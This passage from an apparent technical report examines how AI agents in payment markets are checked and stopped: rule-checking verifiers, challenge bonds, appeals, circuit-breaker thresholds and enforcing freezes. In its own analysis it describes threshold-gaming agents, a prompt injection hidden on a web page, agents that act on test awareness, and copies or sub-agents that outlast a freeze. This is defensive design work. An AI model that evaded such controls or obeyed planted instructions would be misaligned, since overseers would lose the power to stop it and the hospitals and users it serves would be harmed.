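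| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught, original records | Caught, structured records | False alarms, original records | False alarms, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | not changed | 16 of 194 | not changed |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 3 of 51 | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

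AgentDojo accounts for much of the overall detection rate of 63.6%, because its typical violation sends money or a message to the wrong address, which a list of permitted addresses catches. On the other two benchmarks combined, the program caught 18% of violating runs with the original records and 59% with structured ones. An Operator whose agent talks with customers should expect rates closer to these. Better logging can't close the whole gap, because in 81 of the τ³-bench runs that the program still missed, somebody would have to interpret the conversation to decide whether the agent had made up something it told the customer.

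Of the 22 false alarms, 15 also came from ordinary language, because the user had given permission only in prose. One user, for example, asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and supplied her address, but the program flagged the email because the address wasn't on its structured list. The other seven false alarms came from ambiguous policies.

### Why most findings could be false

The effect of a 6.7% false-positive rate on an honest Operator depends on how common violations are. Hua and colleagues calculate the rate as the share of compliant runs that the program flagged, so it can be applied directly to the compliant runs in a market.

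Suppose a market hosts 1,000 runs, 2% of them break a rule, and users challenge every run that the program would flag. Of the 20 violating runs, the program catches 63.6%, or about 13. Of the 980 compliant runs, it flags 6.7%, or about 66. Only 13 of the 79 findings, or 16%, are correct. With structured records, 16 of 88 findings, or about 18%, are correct.

This problem is hard to see in the benchmarks because violations are so common in them. About 70% of the runs contained one, so 451 of the 471 runs (96%) that the program flagged with the original records contained real violations. At the same error rates, 16% of its flags would be correct in the hypothetical market.

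Challenges don't filter out these mistakes, because the verifier reruns the program that produced the flag on the same records and reaches the same answer. The bond discourages users from making claims the program will reject, but a user who can see that the program will wrongly uphold a claim can gain $200 by filing it. The scheme could still deter violations, since a violating run is 57 percentage points more likely to cost the Operator money than a compliant one. However, about five payouts in six would come from the deposits of Operators whose agents had complied.

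Adding a second check that uses different evidence is more promising than reducing the false-positive rate, which would have to fall to about 1.3% before even half the findings were correct. Suppose a person reads the user's instructions in all 79 flagged cases and confirms 90% of the true findings and 10% of the false ones. That leaves about 11 true findings and 7 false ones. At $4 per review, the extra check would cost $316, far less than having someone read all 1,000 runs.

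### Four kinds of verifier

A fixed program is the cheapest verifier. In the tests on Base, filing a challenge cost about half a cent in network fees and the verdict about a fifth of a cent. Checking 10,000 records took a third of a second, so nearly all the delay comes from the three days the Operator has to produce them. The program's typical error, as with the email to the wife, is to miss a permission that nobody entered in the right field.

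An AI judge can read that permission. As a rough guide to cost, *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses about $0.20 a task for the cheapest way of checking a betting market's outcome, a figure from a benchmark of AI search tools. A judgement should take minutes rather than days. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 Polymarket disputes that a vote had already settled, and told them to search only for information from before the decision. The models matched the official result in 71% to 90% of cases. This measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the vote may have been wrong. Consistent answers did not guarantee agreement, since the model with the lowest score still gave the same answer on all three attempts in 86% of cases.

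Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but Hua and colleagues had trouble with much newer ones. They used a committee of Fable 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 to label the violations in τ³-bench and ClawsBench. When two people checked 30 of the ClawsBench runs, they found five violations, only one of which the committee had found. This casts some doubt on the ClawsBench figures in the table above, since the committee's labels decided what counted as a false alarm. These tests also did not cover the risk that, in a real dispute, the records include text from the fraudster who misled the agent, and that this text misleads the AI judge too.

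Human arbitrators cost more and still make mistakes. Liu and colleagues allow $1 for a five-minute check and $4 for a twenty-minute one, based on a recommended minimum of $12 an hour for online research participants. An accountant or a lawyer would charge far more. Each case also has to wait until somebody is free, and the wait grows with the number of cases. Kalshi, a competitor of Polymarket, relies on its own staff to settle markets, so every market needs their attention. Hua and colleagues' two annotators initially disagreed on 3 of the 30 ClawsBench runs, which is a lot when only 5 runs contained a violation by their final count.

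The fourth option is a vote among people who hold a digital token. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which somebody proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The answer stands unless someone else posts an equal bond to dispute it within a set period. On Polymarket, the first dispute usually restarts the question, and a second one sends it to UMA's token holders. Voters who stake more tokens have more votes, and those on the losing side forfeit part of their stake. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, so most questions never reach a vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a delay of 48 to 96 hours for a vote. This fits Nechepurenko's medians of 2.8 to 3.7 days from the second dispute to settlement, depending on the version of the software.

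Most disputes that reach UMA are routine. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 UMA votes, and in 54% of them voters decided that someone had proposed an answer too early. The system is much weaker when a voter stands to profit from the wrong answer. In March 2025, Polymarket had a market, with about $7 million in trading, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the implied probability of "yes" jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had reached no official agreement. UMA's voters settled the market as "yes". One holder allegedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three wallets (CryptoSlate, *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*). Polymarket acknowledged that users had expected a different result but refused refunds (Web3 Is Going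 Just Great, *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*).

This weakness comes from UMA's design, which treats the winning answer as correct, so a corrupt majority keeps its stake and the honest minority loses money. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised betting markets, found that the five largest wallets held 45.6% of the votes and the largest thirteen more than 65%, enough to pass a result. The survey recommends secret ballots because voters who see a large holder backing a false answer may be afraid to vote for the truth. Liu and colleagues also found 24 markets in which a manipulator could have gained more than the stake needed to control the vote. If a market for AI agents relied on such a vote, an Operator facing a large enough penalty could find it cheaper to buy the tokens needed to win the vote than to pay the penalty.

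Kleros, another token-based service, selects jurors for each case, weighting the selection by how many tokens they have staked. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) chose it as the arbitrator for agent disputes in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*. The party that requests arbitration pays the fee, and the losing side's deposit reimburses the winner. Bindschaedler and colleagues take this reimbursement rule from Kleros's documentation and say they did not verify it. They also did not measure how long jurors take, because Kleros doesn't operate on their test network and they had to use a mock arbitrator.

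### Sending each claim to a suitable verifier

Recourse, a system from Bindschaedler and colleagues, sorts claims by the evidence behind them instead of using one verifier for everything. A program can compare payments with a list without paid reviewers, but it is poorly suited to defining "careful". Before an agent may take a risky action, a contract sets out what the agent may act on, how to repair a mistake, which losses count, how to calculate compensation and what evidence the parties must keep. If something goes wrong, the system tries the repair first and pays only for the damage that remains.

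Suppose an agent deletes too many rows from a database. The system restores a saved copy, counts the rows still missing and the minutes of downtime, and applies the contract's formula, up to a cap of $1,000. What happens next depends on the claim:

| Condition | Route |
|---|---|
| The contract did not meet the entry requirements | No claim |
| The agent acted outside the contract's scope, or the harm has no reliable limit | Excluded |
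| The evidence is weak, the repair record is deficient, the payout needs judgement or the collateral is too small | Arbitration |
| None of these problems | Paid through UMA unless someone disputes the claim in time |

Recourse also grades evidence by who signed it. A claim can be handled automatically if the database company signed the record, but it goes to arbitration if only the Operator's own software did. Hua and colleagues' design assumes that events are recorded faithfully. Recourse's rule partly addresses that assumption, because a dishonest Operator can't forge somebody else's signature. However, few companies may be ready to sign such records. All the evidence from Bindschaedler and colleagues' trials with database, code and cloud software came from the Operator's side, so claims based on it would have gone to arbitration under their own rules.

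In a simulation of database failures, Recourse reduced uncompensated harm by about 50% (±12.6 percentage points across ten random starting points) compared with a system that only screened actions and attempted repairs. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 to 2,470 units. Payouts covered 1,198 units of the difference, and the other 1,332 units were harm that never happened because Recourse let fewer risky actions go ahead. An ordinary escrow company applying the same payout rule achieved an identical reduction. The blockchain's advantage is instead that the Operator can't refuse to release the money or block a dispute.

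The router also sent all ten types of deliberately introduced fault to the expected destination. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote the router, its tests and the expected answers, and they accept that this result shows only that the software follows its own specification. Two people who labelled the ten cases independently at first agreed on eight, so the correct route isn't always obvious even to someone who has the contract.

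Recourse excludes irreversible transfers. If the purchasing agent's off-list payments can't be reversed, the hospital would have no claim under Recourse, whereas Hua and colleagues' system would pay the fixed $200 whatever the hospital had lost. A designer has to choose between a precise payout for measurable harms and a rough one for any provable breach.

### Challenge bonds

A bond makes people think before they file a claim. If it is too low, it invites unfounded claims, and if it is too high, it silences real victims. Let q be the claimant's chance of winning, P the payout, b the bond and c the cost of preparing the claim. A claimant who cares only about average returns will file when

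q ≥ (b + c) / (P + b)

If a successful claim pays $200 and takes $4 to prepare, a $20 bond makes filing worthwhile for anyone with at least an 11% chance of winning. A $1 bond lowers the break-even chance to 2.5%, so it would be profitable to file claims in bulk and hope that a few Operators miss the three-day deadline for evidence. A $750 bond, UMA's usual amount, raises the break-even chance to 79%. A hospital with a 70% chance of winning would then not file, and a small clinic might not have $750 to tie up even if it were certain to win.

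The size of the bond matters less for checkable rules. A hospital that holds both the merchant list and the payment record knows it will win and get its bond back. Under a rule that requires judgement, even an honest victim can't be sure of the outcome, so the same bond discourages many more valid claims. It makes sense to require a smaller bond where the verifier has more discretion, and to limit abuse in other ways, such as raising the bond for claimants who lose repeatedly.

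Systems such as UMA and Recourse also need outsiders to dispute false claims, since an undisputed claim succeeds automatically. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate when disputing a claim is profitable. If the claimant's bond is A, the challenger's is D, and the winner takes the loser's bond, a challenger who spends c on checking needs at least a (D + c) / (A + D) chance of winning to break even. With two $750 bonds and $4 of checking, that is just over 50%. With two $5 bonds it is 90%, so hardly anyone will check small claims. In their simulation, unchallenged inflated claims raised losses to about five times the normal level. Reducing only the challenger's bond would attract more checking but also make it cheaper to harass honest claimants.

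A flat bond is also too small when a lot of money is in dispute. In the Ukraine market, a $750 bond was enough to propose an answer, though about $7 million in trading depended on it. A bond that rises with the amount in dispute would have made a false proposal more expensive, but it would not have affected the voters.

### Appeals

An appeal allows the first decision to be quick and cheap, because a better verifier can correct it. *SoK* suggests drawing a larger panel and raising the bond at each stage, so that the process becomes more expensive to capture only when a dispute persists. Liu and colleagues propose a vote followed by an optional review. The vote settles the market immediately, but the voters' stakes stay locked for a period. During that time, anyone who thinks the result was wrong can post a bond and take it to a more trusted reviewer, who can slash the voters responsible and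 use the money to compensate those who suffered losses. The system accepts a dispute for voting only if controlling the vote would put at least as much stake at risk as a false result could earn.

Voters also need a reason to take part. Liu and colleagues used past Polymarket and UMA data to simulate how large a reward would attract enough stake. Under their central assumptions, about $120 was enough in 99% of the markets their system could accept, rising to about $480 if checking took people twenty minutes. One forfeited $750 bond would cover either amount. But their guarantee depends on the reviewer being right and on the question having a right answer. When a rule is vague, an appeal only replaces one person's interpretation with another's. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets, such as the one about the suit, because it makes no sense to slash someone for a wrong vote when nobody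 can say which vote was correct.

Hua and colleagues' system has no appeal on the merits. If an Operator were wrongly found in violation after its agent emailed the right person on the user's written instructions, a reviewer who read those instructions would correct the mistake. The Operator could pay for the review in advance and get a refund if it wins, which would discourage guilty Operators from appealing every finding just to delay payment.

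The agent may keep working during an appeal. Recourse allows this as long as the deposit covers the maximum payout on all open claims and on the next action. But a purchasing agent that makes one bad payment an hour would make almost ninety more during a 3.7-day vote.

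## Setting the threshold, scope and length of a freeze

A freeze could stop the purchasing agent during those 3.7 days, because it needs only a suspicion, while slashing has to wait for the verifier. But it will sometimes stop an agent that did nothing wrong. A designer can tolerate more wrongful freezes than wrongly slashed deposits, since a frozen agent can go back to work afterwards. Still, a hospital that loses its purchasing agent to false alarms twice a week will ask the payment system to switch the breaker off.

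### What to measure

The breaker in the hospital example counts breaches of a single rule. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other possible triggers: an exhausted budget, a burst of attempts to exceed the agent's permissions, a high rate of tool errors, and unusual behaviour. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that maintain computing systems, also trips the breaker when an agent seems stuck, for instance after repeatedly failing to repair the same component. *AgentCity* caps each agent at 40 tool calls per task, and each task at 120 messages, to prevent circular conversations.

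Blocked attempts are an especially convenient trigger. If the payment system already refuses off-list payments, a compromised agent's attempts do no harm, so the breaker can be set to trip only after enough of them to make it fairly certain that something is wrong.

Volume is a worse trigger, although Tomašev and colleagues list it as one. A flu outbreak could triple a hospital's orders in a day, and a breaker that trips on volume would stop the agent when the hospital needs it most. Stock exchanges have the same difficulty. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes price swings that reflect real news from those caused by mood or a sudden need for cash. A halt can calm the second kind but only delays the first. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, advises regulators to look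 for direct evidence of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. For the purchasing agent, this evidence would be off-list payments, duplicate orders, or prices far above the usual ones.

### Window and threshold

Suppose the payment system gives every purchase a harm score from 0 to 1. A compliant agent's scores average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The breaker trips when the average over the last *n* purchases exceeds 0.35. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of that average is 0.2/√n, so the threshold lies this many standard deviations above the compliant agent's norm:

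z = (0.35 − 0.25) / (0.2/√n)

Assuming a normal distribution, a compliant agent trips the breaker in about 0.6% of checks with a window of 25 purchases (z = 2.5) and about 16% with a window of four (z = 1).

The long window is slower to react because it still contains old, good scores when an agent turns bad. If the average score jumps from 0.25 to 0.6, then after *k* bad purchases the average over a window of *n* purchases is about 0.25 + 0.35*k*/*n*. That average passes 0.35 after eight bad purchases with the long window and after two with the short one.

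| Window | Threshold | False trips per check | Purchases until a trip, new average 0.6 | Purchases until a trip, new average 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.35 | 0.6% | 8 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 16% | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.6% | 3 | Only by chance, in 16% of checks |

The false-trip rates understate the difference, because a short window also gives more chances for a mistake. If the system checks each time a window refills, it checks 40 long windows or 250 short ones per 1,000 purchases. At a threshold of 0.35, it would then falsely freeze a compliant agent about 0.25 times with the long window and 40 times with the short one. Suppose a false freeze costs the hospital $50 and a bad purchase costs $100. Each time the agent turns bad, the short window prevents six more bad purchases, which saves $600. Its extra false freezes cost about $2,000 per 1,000 purchases, so it is worth using only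 if the agent turns bad more than three times in that period.

The short window is much more attractive with its threshold raised to 0.5. It still catches the agent that jumped to 0.6 after three purchases, but it often misses an agent that slips to 0.4. To catch both, a designer could run a short window with a high threshold alongside a long window with a low one. Many European exchanges similarly compare the price with the last trade to catch sudden jumps, and with an earlier auction or closing price to catch gradual slides.

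These calculations understate how often the breaker trips falsely, because real scores are rarely independent. One difficult order can produce several high scores in a row. By default, *AgentCity* freezes an agent when its reasoning deviates from its mandate by more than two standard deviations. Even with independent scores, this would stop a compliant agent in about 2.3% of checks if deviations follow a normal distribution.

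The threshold should be wide compared with normal variation and should grow with the activity it governs. The first American stock market circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points. After the 1987 crash, a 250-point fall would have been over 14% of the Dow's level, but in October 1997 a 350-point fall of only 4.54% stopped trading for half an hour. Regulators then switched to percentages. Similarly, three off-list payments an hour are 15% of the payments made by an agent that makes 20 an hour, but 1% for one that makes 300. A percentage suits small errors whose number grows with volume, while a fixed count still makes sense if a single breach is very harmful.

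Old data can mislead whoever sets the threshold. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, warn that data from before a market had a breaker underestimate how often it will trip, because traders act differently once a halt is possible. With agents, old data could also overestimate trips, since some Operators will learn to stay below the threshold. A trial period in which the breaker records trips without freezing anyone gives a good estimate of false positives, but not of how Operators will respond to real freezes.

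### Whom to freeze

Suppose 25 hospitals use copies of the purchasing agent, and the Operator ships a faulty update. The payment system could pool the last four scores from every copy. The average of these 100 scores has a standard deviation of 0.02, so the threshold of 0.35 is five standard deviations above normal, and fewer than one in a million checks causes a false trip. If the update makes every copy bad, the pooled average passes the threshold after 29 bad purchases, during the copies' second round of purchases. Pooling therefore detects a shared fault about as fast as the four-purchase window, with almost none of its false alarms. Each copy still needs its own breaker, because one bad copy among 25 raises the pooled average only to 0.264.

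A group freeze should cover agents that are likely to share the fault, such as those that installed Monday's update or read the same corrupted merchant catalogue. Freezing every agent built on the same model would also stop thousands of agents from Operators that never installed the update. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a breaker that suspends a whole class of agents a kill switch, and treats the authority to use it as a right that somebody holds. The rules should name the holder, because a false trip would stop many businesses at once. When agents belong to several organisations, there may be nobody who can freeze them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that each organisation still governs only its own agents, so oversight across organisations needs a joint arrangement.

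A general halt is for problems caused by agents interacting, such as hundreds of purchasing agents bidding up the last pallets of surgical gloves. Each agent may be obeying its rules, in which case a breaker on a single agent would not trip.

### Responses short of a freeze

Tomašev and colleagues' tiers of response, with the loss of particular tools added between them, could look like this for purchasing agents:

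| Response | Suitable trigger | Cost to a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|
| Higher fee per transaction | Unusual volume | Each order costs more |
| Rate limit | A trip of the short window | Work slows down |
| Human approval, or loss of risky tools | Repeated attempts to exceed permissions | Orders wait for a person |
| Freeze | A trip of the long window | All its work stops |
| General halt | Disorder across many agents | Everyone's work stops |

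The trigger can be sensitive because the early tiers stop short of a freeze. Sixteen false trips in a hundred checks would be intolerable if each froze the agent, but may be acceptable if each only slows it for ten minutes. A rate limit works even on a broken agent that nobody is watching, while a higher fee restrains an agent only if its Operator watches its costs.

Restricting an agent to harmless actions can preserve much of its value. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* allows agents in live systems to read data and propose changes on their own, but requires a person to approve each change and the system to block deletions. A circuit breaker could impose these rules on a suspect agent that normally has wider powers. The purchasing agent could then keep comparing prices and drafting orders for a human buyer to approve.

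*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also proposes a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. If the purchasing agent places one order a minute and every payment waits ten minutes, the long window trips the breaker at the eighth bad order, before any of the eight is paid for. The delay removes the long window's main disadvantage but adds ten minutes to every order. That hardly matters for surgical gloves but would be ruinous in share trading. For actions that have already taken effect, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires every tool with a reversible effect to provide an action that undoes it, so that the breaker itself can, for example, cancel an order.

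Repeated freezes should lead to a stronger response. *AgentCity* sets a default limit of three freezes, with a starting window of twenty minutes, and raises the limit to as many as six for agents with a high reputation. The higher limit spares reliable agents some interruptions, but it also applies to a reliable agent that an attacker has just taken over.

### How long a freeze lasts and how it ends

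Trading halts are short because they only need to give people time to think and place new orders. In Guillaumie and colleagues' data from 2016, halts on most European exchanges averaged about four minutes. Borsa Italiana's lasted five to fifty minutes because the exchange extended a halt if trading would have resumed at a price outside the permitted range.

For most agent faults, a freeze should end when somebody has met a condition, not after a fixed term. A faulty update won't repair itself with time, so the Operator might have to identify the cause, remove the update and cancel the bad orders. A fixed term suits an overloaded service that needs time to recover. Tomašev and colleagues set a condition when they require analysts to classify the anomaly before full operation resumes. They also call for a safe way to resume when an interruption turns out to be unwarranted. An unwarranted freeze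 shouldn't count towards the limit for stronger sanctions.

The length of the window also affects how much staff time reviews take. If 100 compliant agents each make 1,000 purchases a month, a threshold of 0.35 causes about 25 false freezes a month with the long window and about 4,000 with the short one. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 12.5 hours a month with the long window and 2,000 hours with the short one.

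A software circuit breaker is "closed" when it lets calls through, "open" when it blocks them, and "half-open" when it allows a single trial call to test whether the service has recovered. One successful trial is weak evidence about an agent, because an agent that still pays the wrong merchant in one purchase out of five will pass a single trial 80% of the time, but ten in a row only 11% of the time. The payment system could therefore release the purchasing agent for ten small orders, with a buyer checking each one before payment. The trials should look like ordinary work, because an agent or Operator that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. European exchanges reopen in a comparable way, collecting orders without executing them and calculating a single price before they allow normal trading.

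### What trading halts have shown

China's market-wide circuit breaker came into force on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell by 5%, and seven minutes after trading resumed the loss reached 7%. Both halts happened again on 7 January, and the session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose by 2% the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility and speculation.

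Chen and colleagues explain how an approaching halt can speed up selling. Investors can't sell their shares during a halt if the news gets worse, so as the index nears the threshold, those who bought with borrowed money reduce their holdings. The price then has to fall until more pessimistic investors are willing to buy, which brings the halt closer. This acceleration is known as the magnet effect. In the published version (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 fits the theory, with volatility and trading activity rising as the market neared a halt. In the published model, halts make investors worse off overall if most trading serves to share risk, but can make them better off if much of it is irrational speculation.

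The American halts of March 2020 seem to have worked better than China's. Trading stopped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March because the index had fallen 7%, which on 16 March took one second. The index closed down more than 7% on the first three of these days, and 12% on the worst, but it never fell 13%, which would have caused a second halt. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. However, the exchanges and their industry regulator wrote that assessment of their own rules, with advisers from large trading firms. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also reports that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders held back shortly before them instead of rushing to trade.

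More independent assessments are mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices immediately after the same halts, but also more buying of the shares that had fallen hardest. Hui Chen saw no obvious sign beforehand that the market was malfunctioning, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

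Comparing conditions before and after a halt is a poor test of whether the halt worked. Guillaumie and colleagues studied 4,250 European halts and found lower volatility but wider price gaps in the following ten minutes. But exchanges halt trading when volatility is unusually high, so it would often have fallen anyway. An agent freeze can look effective for the same reason. In the harm-score example, a compliant agent that trips the breaker by bad luck has a recent average above 0.35. After its release, its average returns to 0.25, which looks like an improvement of at least 29% even though the agent did not change.

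A better test compares shares that have a breaker with shares that don't. Brogaard and Roshak did this in a 2016 study, reviewed by Guillaumie and colleagues, which was possible because American regulators introduced single-share breakers in stages. They found that shares with breakers had fewer and milder extreme price movements, and they found no magnet effect, though studies in Taiwan and Korea did. A marketplace for agents could copy this method by first switching its breaker on for a randomly chosen half of its agents.

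Halting one part of a system can also disrupt whatever depends on that part. On 24 August 2015, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares. Exchange-traded funds, whose value derives from the shares they hold, opened anyway, without prices for some of those shares, and many plunged. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, there were 1,278 halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products. The missing share prices can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq shares opened on time. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) also records that the largest S&P 500 fund had fallen by more than 5% before the market opened.

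There is some evidence for the opposite effect. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, conclude that halts in falling markets may not improve trading in the halted share but do keep poor trading conditions from spreading to others.

### Which lessons apply to agents

Some of these lessons hold whatever an agent or its Operator wants, because they concern measurement and the dependence between parts of a system. A threshold that is tight relative to normal variation will trip constantly. A pause doesn't remove the cause of a fault, and stopping one part of a connected system can make other parts misbehave.

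The magnet effect, by contrast, depends on motives. A trader can't prevent a market-wide halt by holding back, because one person's sales barely move the index, so the trader gains by selling first. But when an agent is near its own threshold, its next violation may trigger the freeze. An Operator that wants to stay in the market will therefore slow down, and the likely problem is an agent that hovers below the threshold. An Operator that plans to leave has the same motive as the trader, and may make as many bad payments as it can before the freeze. A broken agent that has no information about the breaker will neither slow down nor rush.

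A general halt in an agent market could reproduce the magnet effect fully. If hospitals expect all purchasing to stop at noon, their agents will order early, and the extra orders may cause the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* models share trading and finds that the effect is weaker when volatility triggers the halt instead of a price level. Exempting essential orders from the halt would also reduce the reason to rush. Two breakers with nearby thresholds need extra care. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied a small group of shares in a market collapse and found that, by one measure, the pull of their individual price limits grew six-fold as the market-wide halt came near.

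### How threshold rules fail

An Operator can keep its agent just below a fixed threshold. If the purchasing agent makes two off-list payments an hour, it never trips a breaker set at three, but it makes 336 such payments a week. Aiersilan and Savitt include agents like this, which they call "threshold dancers", in their simulations. A second limit of five payments a week would reduce the number the agent can make without a freeze from 336 to four. However, a hospital with an outdated merchant list would then trigger a freeze more often through innocent purchases.

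Tomašev and colleagues would withhold details of the monitoring from agents to make it harder to game. But a hidden threshold that never changes offers little protection, because an Operator can gradually increase its violations until a freeze reveals the number. Suppose instead that the system draws the limit at random each hour from two, three, four and five. Two payments an hour then lead to a freeze one hour in four, so the Operator gets about eight payments through on average before its agent stops. Honest Operators, meanwhile, can't test their agents against the hidden rule or check that the system applied it fairly. About half of the European exchanges in Guillaumie and colleagues' sample publish their thresholds, and the evidence doesn't settle whether publication helps or harms. Even simple, public rules can keep prices from reflecting news as it arrives and create bad incentives,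 according to Winkelmann and Yao's *Breaking news* (2026).

A competitor can trigger a freeze on purpose. Suppose it hides an instruction on a web page, and the hospital's purchasing agent obeys by making three $1 payments to an unlisted merchant. The hospital spends only $3, but the freeze stops its agent for a day. If the trigger counts complaints, the attack is even easier because the competitor can file them itself.

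One defence is to record where each instruction came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* requires messages between agents to carry their origin, so text from a web page is still labelled as such after three agents have passed it on. The payment system could then block the page and release the agent sooner. It should still freeze the agent at first, because an agent that follows instructions from unknown sources is dangerous whoever is to blame. The labels are useful only if every agent in the chain preserves them.

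A breaker triggered by complaints could count independent complainants instead of total complaints. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) develops this idea for decisions to start or halt an agent. Each side's weight is its effective number of backers multiplied by the strength of their support, and the agent receives computing power only if its supporters lead by a set margin. In the model, broad support can therefore defeat a few wealthy opponents. However, the rule also makes it hard for a single genuine victim to stop an agent. It needs reliable identities, because otherwise a competitor can pose as twenty hospitals. It also leaves open what to do if the agent manipulates the people who vote on it.

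Freezes can push activity elsewhere, although Guillaumie and colleagues found that trading halts in Europe did not. When the main exchange halted a share, trading on the smaller exchanges nearly stopped because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. Older theory had predicted that traders would move to smaller exchanges that still traded the share. Agents that buy supplies have no such reason to wait. If one payment system freezes the purchasing agent, its Operator can route the same orders through another.

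*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests monitoring how agents switch between marketplaces and slowing or pausing activity when the pattern looks dangerous. Marketplaces could also share their freeze notices, but then a false positive in one would shut a compliant agent out of all of them. As a compromise, marketplaces that receive a notice could limit the agent's rate of activity and freeze it only on evidence of their own. Sharing notices also reveals to competing marketplaces which customers an Operator serves.

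Finally, services that depend on a frozen agent may fail. Suppose the purchasing agent handles 600 orders a day, and a human buyer can handle 60. Replacing it completely would take ten buyers on standby, but if only one order in ten is urgent, a single buyer can keep the operating theatres supplied. The hospital has to decide beforehand which orders count as urgent, and the agent shouldn't label them, because a dishonest Operator would have it mark every order urgent.

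One freeze can also set off others. A hospital's scheduling agent that asks the frozen purchasing agent for delivery dates will get only errors. If its own breaker trips on a high error rate, it stops too, and so may the agents that rely on it. The payment system can prevent this by returning a distinct "frozen" message that other breakers don't count as an error. The scheduling agent still needs instructions for that case, such as using the last confirmed delivery date and alerting a person. Someone has to write and test those instructions before the first freeze.

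## Making a freeze take effect in running systems

When a breaker trips, the payment system marks the purchasing agent as frozen. The agent stops only if everything that can act for it checks that mark or loses the means to act. The harness carries out the agent's actions, so sending the model a message isn't enough. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an order to stop achieves little while the agent's tools still work. A freeze therefore has to work even when the agent ignores it, whether through a fault or because its Operator wants the payments to continue.

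### What has to stop

A freeze can act at several points, and each leaves something running.

| Where the freeze acts | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Model | New decisions | Programs the agent has already started, and orders it has already placed |
| Credentials | Use of the accounts they open | Use of other accounts, and of tokens that a service accepts without checking for cancellation |
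| Network gateway | Traffic through the gateway | Traffic by any other route |
| Computer the agent runs on | The agent's own process | Copies and sub-agents on other computers |
| Payment queue | Orders that haven't gone out | New orders through another payment system |

It is easy to overlook an agent's tokens, the temporary credentials that save a program from logging in for every request. Some services check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, so they keep accepting it after its issuer cancels it. If the purchasing agent makes one payment a minute and its token lasts an hour, it could make up to 60 more payments. A five-minute token would limit it to five. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues for short-lived credentials that an organisation can revoke. He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest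 in the subject, but the calculation above supports his case for short-lived credentials.

An agent can also pass a token to a sub-agent or start a copy of itself, so responders need a list of which credentials derive from which. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, tells organisations to compile this list before an incident. It should include the keys and service accounts that programs use, the tokens they have delegated, and the services that trust one another. Without it, responders have to search for sub-agents that are still paying merchants.

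### A payment agent during a freeze

Suppose the purchasing agent places about one order a minute and makes its third off-list payment of the hour at 10:00. The breaker trips, the payment system suspends the agent's credentials, and the agent's next request fails. But six orders are already waiting in the queue. If the queue checks credentials only when an order arrives, all six will go out over the next few minutes. A sub-agent that deals with glove suppliers has its own token, valid until 10:40, and could make forty more payments. At 10:15 a timer on the Operator's server starts a fresh copy of the agent, which requests new credentials.

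To close these gaps, the payment system has to check credentials again as each order leaves the queue, cancel every token derived from the agent's, and refuse to issue new ones to the copy. It can refuse only if it can identify the copy as belonging to the same Operator. The payment system cannot switch off the timer, so the Operator has to do that.

None of this reverses the three off-list payments. The first, from 9:20, has already reached the merchant's bank, so the hospital now needs a refund from the merchant or a payout from the Operator's deposit. The other two may still be in processing. The payment system can try to cancel them, but that takes a separate request, which may fail or come too late. If the agent had paid on a blockchain, a confirmed transfer would be final. So when the freeze begins, someone should receive a list of the payments in progress and be responsible for trying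 to stop or recover each one.

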